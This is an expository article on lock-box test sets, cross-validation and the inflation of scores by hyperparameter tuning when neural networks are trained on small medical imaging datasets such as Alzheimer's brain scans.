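# Lock-box test sets and cross-validation for neural networks trained on small medical imaging datasets

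## Training, tuning and testing on a small set of scans

A lock box is a group of patients whose scans researchers set aside before developing a diagnostic model and use only once, to test the finished model. In cross-validation, researchers divide patients into groups and use each group in turn to test a model trained on the others. Researchers who train neural networks on medical images often use the two together, because they rarely have many patients. A typical study has a few hundred scans, and a few thousand counts as a lot.

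A neural network can be treated here as a long formula that turns a scan into a number, such as the probability that the patient has Alzheimer's disease. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training starts the weights at random values, compares the network's output with the known diagnosis for a handful of patients at a time, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the data, the outputs usually match the diagnoses. With a small data set, it is hard to tell whether they would also match for a new patient.

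### Why a perfect training score says little

A brain scan stored as 80 × 96 × 80 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) contains 614,400 numbers per patient, and an imaging network may have several million weights. The training set has perhaps 500 diagnoses, each a yes or a no. Many different settings of the weights therefore reproduce all 500 diagnoses, and some of them do it by relying on accidental details, such as the tilt of one patient's head or a patch of noise in another patient's scan. A network that relies on such details has memorised its training patients.

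Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily a neural network can memorize its training data. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones that had no relation to the images. A network with 1,649,402 parameters matched 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did not prevent the perfect fit. The network had about 33 parameters for each of the 50,000 training images. If it were trained on 400 patients, it would have about 4,100 parameters per patient.

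Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n samples, each described by d numbers. For 500 patients with the scans above, such a network has 2 × 500 + 614,400 = 615,400 weights, fewer than many imaging networks have. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiment with random labels, ordinary training found weights that fit the labels.

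A perfect training score is not a warning sign for modern networks, although classical intuition treated it as one. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on the true labels, it again reached 100% on the training images, but scored 85.75% on the test images. This good model therefore had the same training score as the earlier, useless one.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why learning theory does not settle how well a neural network will do on new data. The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the share of training patients whom a model misclassifies and the probability that it misclassifies a new patient from the same population. Classical learning theory puts an upper bound on this gap when the family of possible models is restricted enough for the size of the sample. Neural networks belong to families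 so rich that the bound is too high to be informative. Newer accounts suppose that training tends to find "simple" solutions among all those that fit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity with a small gap. A researcher with 500 scans therefore has to keep some patients out of training, because the network's performance on people it was not fitted to can only be measured on those patients.

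### Settings that training does not learn

Training adjusts the parameters. Everything that a researcher or a search program chooses around the training is a hyperparameter, including the learning rate (the size of each shift in the weights), the number of layers, the image resolution and the number of brain regions. *I tried a bunch of things* (Hosseini, Powell and colleagues, 2020), a study of classifiers for brain recordings, also includes the rules for rejecting bad recordings, the filter settings and even the choice between types of classifier.

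Early stopping and switching architectures are both forms of tuning, even when the researcher runs no search program. In early stopping, the researcher scores the network on a separate group of patients after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score. A run of 100 passes in effect compares 100 candidate models and uses those patients to select one. Similarly, a researcher who tries one published network, dislikes the result and switches to another has tuned on the patients used to produce that result.

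Data therefore have three jobs. Training data fit the parameters, validation data compare hyperparameter settings, and test data score the finished model.

Papers use the word "validation" inconsistently. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them (58.7%) "validation" meant tuning, in 74 (36.8%) it meant testing the finished model, and in 9 (4.5%) it meant both. A reported "validation accuracy" of 90% may therefore have been measured on patients whose scans were used to choose the settings, which makes it much less trustworthy than if those scans had played no part in any choice. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* (2021), a systematic review, found the same ambiguity, which made it hard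 to tell whether studies had used an independent external test set.

Regulators also disagree on what "validation" means. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act follows the machine-learning usage, in which validation data are used to tune a system's "non-learnable parameters" and testing data are used to confirm its performance before it goes on the market. In American device regulation, validation means the final confirmation that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning. The FDA has not yet finalized the guidance and has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda.

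The term "test set" is also ambiguous. Hosseini and colleagues point to two well-known works that define it incompatibly. When they describe cross-validation themselves, they use it for the part of the data left out in each round, which a researcher may well check repeatedly while tuning. They proposed the term "lock box" because "test set" and "hold-out set" are both used inconsistently. A lock box is a test set on which nobody scores a model until every choice is final.

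### Five folds, with and without a lock box

For example, five-fold cross-validation on 500 patients, of whom 150 have the disease, shuffles them into five folds of 100, preferably with 30 ill patients in each. In the first round, the researcher trains a network on folds 2 to 5 and scores it on fold 1. In the second, the researcher trains another network, with new random weights, on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and scores it on fold 2. After five rounds there are five networks, and every patient has received exactly one prediction from a network that did not train on them. If the five accuracies are 78%, 83%, 80%, 76% and 83%, the cross-validated accuracy is their average, 80%.

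Tuning repeats the whole procedure for each candidate setting. Twenty candidates need 100 training runs, and the researcher keeps the setting with the best average. That choice uses data from all 500 patients, so none are left for an independent test.

In a lock-box design, the researcher sets aside 100 patients at random, 30 of them ill, before any training or tuning begins. Five-fold cross-validation divides the other 400, the development set, into folds of 80. Each round trains a network on 320 patients and scores it on the 80 in the validation fold. The researcher compares settings on these folds for as long as necessary. Once every choice is fixed, the researcher can train one last network on all 400, and then scores that network on the 100 patients in the lock box.

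| | Cross-validation on all 500 | Lock box of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients available for tuning | 500 | 400 |
| Patients in each fold | 100 | 80 |
| Patients in each training run | 400 | 320 |
| Patients untouched by tuning | 0 | 100 |

Getting an independent score from a lock box leaves every network in the tuning phase with 80 fewer patients to train on, as the third row shows. Nested cross-validation instead uses each fold in turn as the lock box and chooses the settings by a separate inner cross-validation on the remaining folds.

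Keeping each test fold reasonably large matters more than the number of folds. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a review in which the contributors argue with one another, gives the standard recommendation of 10% to 20% of the data per test fold, which means five to ten folds. In it, Varoquaux warns against leave-one-out, where each test fold is a single patient, because one patient gives a poor measure of error and many rounds do not make up for that.

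The same review contains a dispute about whether to split the data by individual record or by patient. One patient may contribute several visits, or a hundred two-dimensional slices from a single scan. If some slices land in training and others in the validation fold, a network can score well by recognising the person, a form of leakage (any route by which information about test patients reaches training or tuning). Varoquaux argues that a method for diagnosing new patients needs testing on new patients, so all of a patient's data must stay together. Little objects that people differ so much that leaving out whole individuals can give the training and test data different distributions. The network then underfits, and the error estimate is wrong for a different reason. He adds that splitting by patient does nothing about other confounds. If all the healthy people in a data set are younger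 than the ill ones, a network that detects age will appear to detect disease under either kind of split.

Little's point about the confounds is right, but for diagnosis the case for splitting by patient seems stronger. A clinic will use the model on people whose scans were not in the training data, so a test in which the network can recognise patients from training doesn't measure the performance the clinic needs. For a device that follows one person over time, it makes more sense to hold back that person's later measurements for testing.

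A 2026 systematic review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that about half of the studies it covered used k-fold cross-validation (k being the number of folds) and 80 others (28.8%) used a single fixed split. Ten folds were the most common choice, used in 73 studies, compared with 47 that used five. Leave-one-out appeared in 37 studies, and nested cross-validation in only 11. Only 4% of all the studies tested their model on a completely separate data set.

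### What the scores measure and how far they can be off

Plain accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, is misleading when one group is larger than the other. In the example above, a model that labels everyone healthy is right for 350 of 500 patients, an accuracy of 70%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on ill patients and the accuracy on healthy patients. For this model these are 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

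Both measures depend on a chosen cut-off above which the network's numerical output counts as "ill". The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need a cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Suppose two ill patients get outputs of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

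Any of these scores would have come out differently with other test patients. For accuracy the size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a model's true accuracy is p, each test patient is like a toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability p. One such toss has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent patients divides the variance by n, so the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is

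√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.8 and 100 patients in the lock box, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%. The n in the formula is the number of patients, so a hundred slices from one patient count as one.

The formula also treats the network as fixed. Training again from other random weights, or on another split of the same patients, would produce a network with a somewhat different true accuracy, and one test set is not enough to measure how different. *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing* (2025) criticizes the usual single split because the small test set gives a score with large variance, and that variance is typically unknown when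 there is only one test set.

Researchers disagree about how best to use scans from 500 patients. Some would lock away a portion for testing, accepting a smaller development set to get a score that tuning hasn't influenced. Others would use every patient in nested cross-validation, because a test set of 100 patients gives only a rough score and those patients could have helped improve the model. Still others think neither approach can make up for a small sample from one hospital, and that the only remedy is to add more patients, including some from other hospitals.

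## How repeated tuning inflates a cross-validated score

Cross-validation gives a fair score to a pipeline (the full sequence of steps from raw scan to diagnosis) that the researcher fixed in advance. When the researcher tries many pipelines and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is too high on average, because part of the best pipeline's lead is usually luck. Researchers who disagree about lock boxes agree that cross-validation has this weakness.

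With a fixed pipeline, the left-out patients give a fair score, because nobody uses the result to change anything. Strictly, the score measures the pipeline, not a particular network. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that the network that goes into use is normally a new one, trained on all the patients. If more data produce better networks, the score is slightly too low for this final network, since each cross-validated network learns from only some of the patients. For the score to stay fair, according to Hosseini and colleagues, researchers who have seen it must not change the pipeline to get a better score from the same data.

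Tuning inflates a cross-validated score when the researcher uses that score to choose the settings. Suppose ten settings are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 75%. On a sample of 200 patients, one might score 73% and another 78% by chance. The researcher keeps the one with 78% and reports that score, which is three percentage points above its true accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues call this kind of overfitting "over-hyping" because it comes from tuning the hyperparameters.

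### How far the winning score exceeds the truth

The size of the excess is easy to work out when all candidates are equally good. Let m candidates have the same true accuracy p. Candidate i then has the cross-validated score

score(i) = p + s · z(i),

where s is the standard error and z(i) is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With a few hundred patients, z(i) roughly follows a normal distribution. The candidate with the highest score is the one with the largest z, so for independent candidates the expected winning score is

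p + s · e(m),

where e(m) is the expected value of the largest of m standard normal numbers. For a single candidate, e(1) = 0, which is the fair score of a fixed pipeline. For two candidates it is 0.56, for ten 1.54, and for forty 2.16. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the first few candidates, and a researcher who tries ten settings by hand has already incurred about 70% of what a search over forty would produce.

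Real candidates are not independent, because the researcher scores them all on the same patients. Most candidates will get a patient with a blurred scan wrong and a textbook case right, so their scores rise and fall together. To include this, split the noise into a shared part c and a part u(i) that belongs to one candidate:

z(i) = √r · c + √(1 − r) · u(i).

If c and all the u(i) are independent standard normals, any two candidates' scores have correlation r. The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and over repeated samples it averages to zero. Only the individual parts contribute, which leaves

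expected excess = s · √(1 − r) · e(m).

If a researcher compares 40 candidates on 200 patients and each has a true accuracy of 0.75, the standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031. If the scores are independent, the highest one exceeds the true accuracy by an average of 0.031 × 2.16, or about 6.6 percentage points, so the researcher reports 81.6% on average for a model that achieves 75%. If the scores correlate at 0.9, the average excess shrinks to 2.1 points.

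At a correlation of 0.9, any two candidates differ on only 7 or 8 of the 200 patients, with one right and the other wrong, compared with 75 if their scores were independent. Candidates that vary only in learning rate are probably closer to the 0.9 case, and candidates with different architectures or inputs further from it. Few studies report r, so these figures are not estimates for any particular study.

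A confidence interval around the winning score doesn't correct the inflation. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, but the winner of 40 independent candidates exceeds its true accuracy by 2.16 standard errors on average, so the interval would miss the true accuracy more often than not. If the candidates' scores are correlated at r = 0.9, the average excess falls to 0.68 standard errors, and the interval would usually contain the true accuracy but be centered too high.

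The winning score can be too high even when some candidates are better than others. Tsamardinos and colleagues give a short proof from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The winning score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true performance of the best candidate, which the winner's true performance can't exceed. The proof doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. It also doesn't give the size of the excess, which they say depends on the number of candidates, the correlation between them, the sample size and how much better the best candidate is than the rest. If one candidate is far better than the others, it wins without needing a lucky score, so its score is nearly unbiased.

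Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the excess. They scored eight configurations of one language model on the same 64 questions, drawn at random from a large benchmark, and repeated the draw 20,000 times. The winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.09 points on average; a normal model with the measured correlations predicted 3.05. When each configuration got its own 8 questions, which made the noise independent and larger, the excess was 18.87 points.

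The normal model can also be very inaccurate. For three groups of candidates that were all more than 95% accurate, scored on 8 cases each, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but Viakhirev and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.4. Its errors shrank as the number of cases grew, so its estimate for 200 patients and an accuracy of 75% should be reasonable.

In the experiment with 64 shared questions, the selected configuration's true accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best one. The selection worked quite well, even though the reported score was 3 points too high. Repeated tuning can therefore inflate a score without leading to a bad choice of model, and the evidence for inflated scores is much stronger than the evidence for bad choices.

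### Tuning on data with nothing to find

The inflation is easy to see in data without any signal, because the true performance is known to be at chance level. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 such data sets, each with 40 samples, 20 per class. Each sample consisted of 6,000 random numbers representing gene activity. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation. The shrunken centroids method assigns a sample to the class with the more similar average profile, and its one hyperparameter controls how many genes count. The support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, and here it had two hyperparameters. They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

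| | Shrunken centroids | SVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cross-validated error of the winning setting | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Mean error on new samples | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Data sets with a winning error below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

About one in five data sets of pure noise thus produced an apparent accuracy above 70% after only one or two hyperparameters were tuned. That is a large effect, but a 40-sample study is very small, even for medical imaging.

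Varma and Simon also tried nested cross-validation, leaving out one sample at a time. For shrunken centroids on data without signal, the mean error estimate was 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. For the SVM on data in which 10 of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, the estimate was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. They attributed both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the first gap, because more training data doesn't reduce the error when there is no signal. A more likely reason is that removing one sample from a balanced set leaves its class in the minority, which can bias the classifier towards the other class.

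Hosseini and colleagues ran two simulations on real brain recordings so that the noise would have a realistic structure. They used EEG (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from 24 people who watched fast streams of letters containing one or two digits. The classifier had to predict from the EEG whether a trial contained one digit or two. Before the analysis, they shuffled the labels within each person, which removed any real relation between the EEG and the labels and made the true AUROC 0.5.

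The first simulation imitates a researcher who compares 40 classifiers once and keeps the best. They were three types of SVM and linear discriminant analysis (a simpler method that separates the classes with a straight boundary), each at ten strengths of regularization. In each of 1,000 runs, Hosseini and colleagues randomly split the 24 people into 12 for tuning and 12 for the lock box, and scored every classifier by five-fold cross-validation. The score was an AUROC averaged over many pairs of moments in the trial, one for training and one for testing. The winners had a mean AUROC of 0.516 on the tuning half, and the same settings gave 0.500 on the lock box.

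This result is consistent with the formula above. The lock-box scores had a variance of 0.0002, which gives a standard error of about 0.014. With 40 independent candidates, the formula predicts an excess of about 0.03. The observed excess of 0.016 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the candidates' scores. The study doesn't report that correlation, so this comparison shows only that the formula gives a sensible magnitude.

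Even an excess as small as 0.016 can be enough to produce a false discovery. Hosseini and colleagues show one run in which the winning classifier performed significantly above chance well after the digit had disappeared from the screen. Working memory researchers look for this pattern as a sign that the brain is holding on to the information. The lock box for that run showed no significant effect. They chose the run by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

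Their second simulation imitates a long automated search. An SVM received 64 frequency components of the EEG, each multiplied by a weight, and the 64 weights were the hyperparameters. A genetic algorithm started with ten random sets of weights, scored each by cross-validation, kept the best, and made ten slightly altered copies of it. It continued this way for 400 generations, so each search scored about 4,000 candidates. The researchers ran the search 16 times, each time locking away a different random 15% of the trials.

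By the last generation, the AUROC on the tuning data was significantly above chance in all 16 runs. It was significant in only one of the 16 lock boxes, about the number expected by chance at the 5% threshold. Scores rose over the generations on the tuning data but not on the lock boxes.

The significance test did not protect against this inflation, because it compared a tuned score with untuned ones. For each run, Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the labels another 1,000 times and retrained the SVM each time, but kept the weights that the search had found for the original labels. Repeating the whole search for every shuffle would have made the comparison fair, but would have required 1,000 more searches per run.

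These results came from SVMs and discriminant analysis on EEG from 24 people, not from neural networks on scans. The derivation doesn't depend on the type of classifier, so tuning imaging networks must inflate their scores too. The size of the inflation could be quite different, because the number of patients, the number of candidates and the correlation between candidates all differ.

### Tuning when there is a real signal

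The inflation is often smaller when the data contain some signal, as they must for a diagnostic model to be useful. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied 13 benchmark data sets, several of them medical. Their classifier was kernel ridge regression, which compares a new case with the training cases and weighs them by similarity. They tuned its two hyperparameters in two ways. The first was to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the chosen settings, as happens when a researcher settles the details in a preliminary study. The second was to tune afresh within every round of cross-validation.

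Tuning once on all the data gave a lower error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on breast cancer data, where the error was 26.28% with tuning outside the cross-validation and 27.47% with tuning inside it. A one-point difference is much smaller than the 8 to 12 points that Varma and Simon found on pure noise, but Cawley and Talbot note that it is often as large as the difference between competing algorithms. A reported one-point improvement over an earlier method may therefore be due entirely to extra tuning.

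Cawley and Talbot also showed that tuning can make the model itself worse. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 cases each from an artificial problem with known probabilities, and on each set they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation. The average cross-validated error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

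The problem was worse with more hyperparameters. On the 13 benchmarks, Cawley and Talbot compared the basic classifier with a version that has a separate hyperparameter for every input feature. The flexible version had a significantly higher test error on most of the benchmarks, even though it includes the basic one as a special case and so could never do worse with perfect tuning. On the heart data, with 170 training cases and 13 features, cross-validation would have selected the flexible version because it had the better score, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the basic version.

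Later evidence suggests that this sort of damage does occur, but not usually. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the tuning runs of seven large studies, which included neural networks. Among runs where tuning had at some point produced a measurable gain on test data, the final choice did as well on that data as any earlier front-runner in about 60% of cases, and worse than the first setting tried in about 10%. The studies varied a lot, and some had almost no runs that ended up worse than the first setting.

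### Why the effect grows as samples shrink

The standard error s in the formula is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. Halving the excess therefore takes four times as many patients. The table continues the example with 40 equally good candidates and a true accuracy of 75%.

| Patients | Excess with independent scores | Excess at r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.2 points | 4.2 points |
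| 200 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 800 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 3,200 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |

Small samples probably also lower the correlation. Networks trained on few patients depend more on accidental details of those patients, so networks trained with different settings disagree more often. If so, a small study belongs higher in the table and closer to the column for independent scores.

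Measurements on real data also show inflated scores. According to Tsamardinos and colleagues, earlier experiments with fewer than 100 samples often found the AUROC too high by 5% to 10%. In *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008), an SVM predicted the prognosis of 78 patients from their gene activity. The lowest cross-validated error across different numbers of genes was 29%, but the estimate rose to 37% when a second layer of cross-validation accounted for choosing the number of genes.

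Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, concluded that the bias from choosing the lowest cross-validated error matters only when features far outnumber cases. They tested five classifiers on simulated data with and without a real signal. With 400 cases and 100 features, the lowest error was at most 2.7 points too low, even without a signal. With 40 cases and 1,000 features, it was up to 11.6 points too low without a signal and up to 5.1 with one.

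Imaging datasets fit that description, with hundreds of thousands of voxels but only a few hundred patients. But the simulations changed the number of cases and the number of features together, so they can't show which change was responsible. The formula suggests that the tenfold drop in cases caused much of the effect, since it alone multiplies the standard error by about three. A study with 400 scans may therefore be less affected than its number of voxels suggests.

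Schneider and colleagues varied the sample size separately, analysing 14,400 tuning runs of 500 random settings each on ten classification problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 records. Averaged over accuracy, AUROC and a third measure, the gap between the best-scoring setting's tuning score and its test score was 0.013 smaller with 1,000 records than with 500, and 0.026 smaller with 5,000. The validation method mattered about as much. Compared with a single 80/20 split into training and validation data, five-fold cross-validation reduced the gap by 0.020, and five-fold cross-validation repeated five times with new folds reduced it by 0.028. The gap was 0.017 larger for the small neural network than for a simple linear model. The data were tables of measurements, not images, but many imaging studies have about 500 records.

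## The case for a lock box opened once

Calculating how far tuning has inflated a score requires the number of candidates and the correlation between their scores. Researchers who tune partly by hand usually know neither. After a poor result they may raise the image resolution, drop a few blurred scans or borrow a colleague's architecture, and they rarely keep a list. Hosseini and colleagues point out that papers typically leave out the attempts that led to the final analysis, so readers can't reconstruct the list either. In their informal survey of studies that classify brain data, few papers documented adequate precautions.

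A lock box makes the list unnecessary. Suppose development produces a network f after any number of attempts. If no information about the locked patients has influenced f, they are like any other new patients from the same population, and f's expected score on them is its true performance. The researcher evaluates only one candidate on these patients, and e(1) = 0.

A lock box gives the researcher a score that tuning can't have inflated, and the gap between this score and the cross-validated one indicates how much tuning inflated the latter. Hosseini and colleagues relied on this comparison in their simulations with shuffled labels. They stress that a long search can overfit just as badly with a lock box as without one.

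Nested cross-validation also gives a fair score, but only if the researcher repeats the whole tuning in every outer fold without using anything learned from the others. A program can do this, but a person who has seen in the first fold that a higher resolution helps can't forget it in the second. Hosseini and colleagues therefore recommend nested cross-validation for automated tuning, and a lock box, preferably a very large one, for tuning partly by hand. They also prefer the lock box when the chosen settings are themselves of interest. For example, if the brain region is a hyperparameter, nested cross-validation may pick a different region in each fold, which makes it hard to say which region the accuracy came from.

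Saeb and his co-authors make a related argument in their part of the review by Little and colleagues. They write that even if an algorithm has never seen the test patients, "the algorithm developer certainly has", and may adjust the settings to suit them. They consider this the most important problem with cross-validation by patient. They propose either using a large data set with the test patients isolated from the beginning or running a preregistered replication.

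Machine-learning competitions already work this way. The organisers give contestants sample data and keep the final test data to themselves, or release them only a few days before the end. They disqualify contestants who access the test data more often than the rules allow, and in 2015 the Chinese company Baidu fired a researcher over such a case.

### When the score disappoints

If the lock-box score is disappointing, researchers may try a new analysis, but Hosseini and colleagues say they must then refill the box with new data. They can recruit more patients or use a reserve set aside at the start. Reshuffling the same patients doesn't work. If a researcher draws a new box of 100 from the 500 patients in the earlier example, about 80 will come from the old development set, which was already used for tuning, and the rest from the old box, whose score prompted the new analysis.

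Refilling the box also gives the researcher another chance at a lucky score. Suppose a researcher fills three boxes with 100 cases each and tests an equally good model on each box. If the models' true accuracy is 80% and the researcher reports only the best result, that result will be about 3.4 points too high on average (0.85 standard errors of four points each). So the researcher has to report every box. Hosseini and colleagues also ask reviewers to accept less impressive results, since lock-box scores will usually be lower than those in the existing literature.

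### Preregistration and blind analysis

Hosseini and colleagues describe two alternatives that use every patient's data in the final score. In preregistration, researchers deposit a complete analysis plan, including all hyperparameters, on a public server before they analyse the data. Cross-validation of such a fixed pipeline gives a fair score. In a Registered Report, reviewers also help to shape the plan in advance, and the journal publishes the result however it turns out.

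Preregistration prevents researchers from tuning on the data at all. This is a severe restriction for neural networks, because settings that suited another scanner or disease may work badly on the new scans. If the score is low, researchers can't tell whether the scans lack the information or the settings were wrong. Hosseini and colleagues consider preregistration clearly the best choice when the analysis plan already exists.

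Blind analysis lets researchers tune a pipeline while the real result stays hidden. Physicists adopted it after several false discoveries. One was the "split A2" of 1967, an apparent double peak in measurements of a particle, which disappeared when more data were collected. In one version, the researcher scrambles the labels, adds an artificial signal to some of the records and tunes the pipeline to detect that signal. The researcher then removes the signal, restores the labels and scores the pipeline on all the data without changing it further.

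With brain scans, the artificial signal might be a small dark patch in half the images. But the best settings for finding a dark patch may not be the best for finding the diffuse shrinkage of Alzheimer's disease. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the labels can prevent researchers from developing an effective analysis and recommend a lock box in that case.

| | What researchers may tune | Patients behind the final score | Main cost |
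| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preregistration | Nothing | All | The settings may suit the data badly |
| Blind analysis | Everything, without the real labels | All | The artificial signal may be a poor guide |
| Lock box | Everything, on the development set | Those in the box | Fewer patients for development, and a less precise score |

Researchers can also combine these methods. Blind analysis reduces overfitting by tuning, and a lock box added to it measures what is left.

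### The procedure

With the 500 patients of the earlier example, 150 of them ill, the steps are as follows.

1. Group the data by patient. All visits, slices and copies of scans from one person go into the box together or stay out together.
2. Draw the box at random within strata, so that it resembles the development set in the share of ill patients and preferably also in age, sex and scanner.
3. Lock the box before doing anything else. Save the list of patients and keep their scans where the training program can't read them. Even a pilot analysis on all 500 can leak information if its results narrow the range of settings for the later search.
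4. Cross-validate and tune on the other 400 for as long as necessary. In each round, fit every step that learns from data, such as normalisation, on the training folds alone.
5. Freeze the pipeline, including the preprocessing, the rules for excluding scans, the cut-off for calling a patient ill and the measure of performance. Decide which network to score.
6. Open the box and score the frozen pipeline once.
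7. Report the cross-validated score and the lock-box score together.

At an accuracy of about 80%, the score on a lock box of 100 cases has a standard error of four percentage points. A cross-validated score of 80% and a lock-box score of 76% are therefore compatible with no inflation in the cross-validated score.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest opening the box when the paper is ready for submission. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, waited until the end of peer review, so they couldn't use results from the locked patients to tune their models while making changes reviewers requested. They used scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public collection, and locked away those of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people of similar age and sex.

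They also tested their pipelines on two artificial data sets. The first consisted of noisy copies of one person's scan with random diagnoses, so a pipeline without leaks should have a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the second, they darkened the left half of the brain in one group and the right half in the other, so the accuracy should be 100%. All their pipelines produced the expected scores. A check like this takes little time, and a score well above 50% on the first data set would suggest a leak.

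### Which network to score

Five-fold cross-validation leaves the researcher with five networks, and what the lock-box score describes depends on what the researcher does with them.

Wen and colleagues scored each of the five networks on the people in the lock box and averaged the results. Both this average and the cross-validated score describe a typical network trained on four fifths of the development set, or 320 patients in the running example, so apart from chance, only tuning should make the two differ. Averaging is therefore the best way to measure how much tuning inflates the cross-validated score. The separate scores also show how much the networks vary. In one of the team's experiments, five networks with the same settings had balanced accuracies from 79% to 85% on the same 200 people. But a clinic can't use an average of five accuracies, because it needs one network or a rule for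 combining several.

An ensemble averages the outputs of the five networks for each patient and then applies the cut-off. Suppose an ill patient gets outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the cut-off is 0.5. Four of the five networks are right about this patient, so their average accuracy is 80%. The ensemble's output is 0.68, which is above the cut-off, so the ensemble is right. As long as most of the networks are right about most patients, the ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than the networks do on average.

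The lock-box score then describes the five-network ensemble, which a clinic could use. But cross-validation can't provide a matching score for the ensemble, because four of the five networks trained on each patient in the development set. The ensemble may score higher on the lock box than the single networks did in cross-validation, which can hide inflation in the cross-validated score.

The researcher can also retrain one network on all 400 development patients with the chosen settings. The lock-box score then describes this particular network, including the effect of its random starting weights. The network trains on 25% more patients than each network behind the cross-validated score. This can raise its lock-box score and so also hide inflation in the cross-validated score. Retraining leaves no validation fold for early stopping, so the researcher has to fix the number of passes through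 the data beforehand, for example at the average over the five folds.

A cross-validated score measures the pipeline rather than one network, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how well a method works with about 320 training patients. A hospital about to install a particular network needs to know that network's error, which a lock box can measure. Researchers have to choose among the three options before opening the box, because scoring all three and reporting the best would be tuning on the locked patients.

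### What the locked patients showed about Alzheimer's disease

Wen and colleagues compared networks that analysed the whole brain, the area around the hippocampus, small cubes of the scan or single slices. Eight versions distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with cross-validated balanced accuracies between 74% and 88%. On the 200 people in the lock box, each version scored within three points of its cross-validated accuracy. The standard error for 200 people is about 2.5 points, so there was no sign that cross-validation had inflated the accuracies.

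The networks showed some sign of overfitting by tuning on a harder task, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Five of the six network versions scored three to seven points lower on the locked patients than in cross-validation, and the sixth scored the same. An SVM, which Wen and colleagues tuned by nested cross-validation, scored five to six points higher on the locked patients, so those patients were probably not unusually difficult. Overfitting by tuning is a plausible reason for the networks' lower scores, but the networks also used early stopping, which would by itself make their cross-validated scores somewhat too high. All these comparisons used the same locked patients, so they are not independent evidence.

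### Leakage between the box and the development set

Leakage can spoil a lock-box score even if nobody opens the box early, most obviously when data from one person are on both sides.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of data leakage by deliberately splitting the development data by slice instead of by patient. Each scan provided 129 slices, so nearly every person had slices in both the training and validation folds. Balanced accuracy was 100% in all five cross-validation folds but 75% on the people in the lock box. This gap exposed the leak because Wen and colleagues had drawn the lock box by patient. When they also split the development data by patient, the same kind of network scored 79% in cross-validation and 76% on the lock box.

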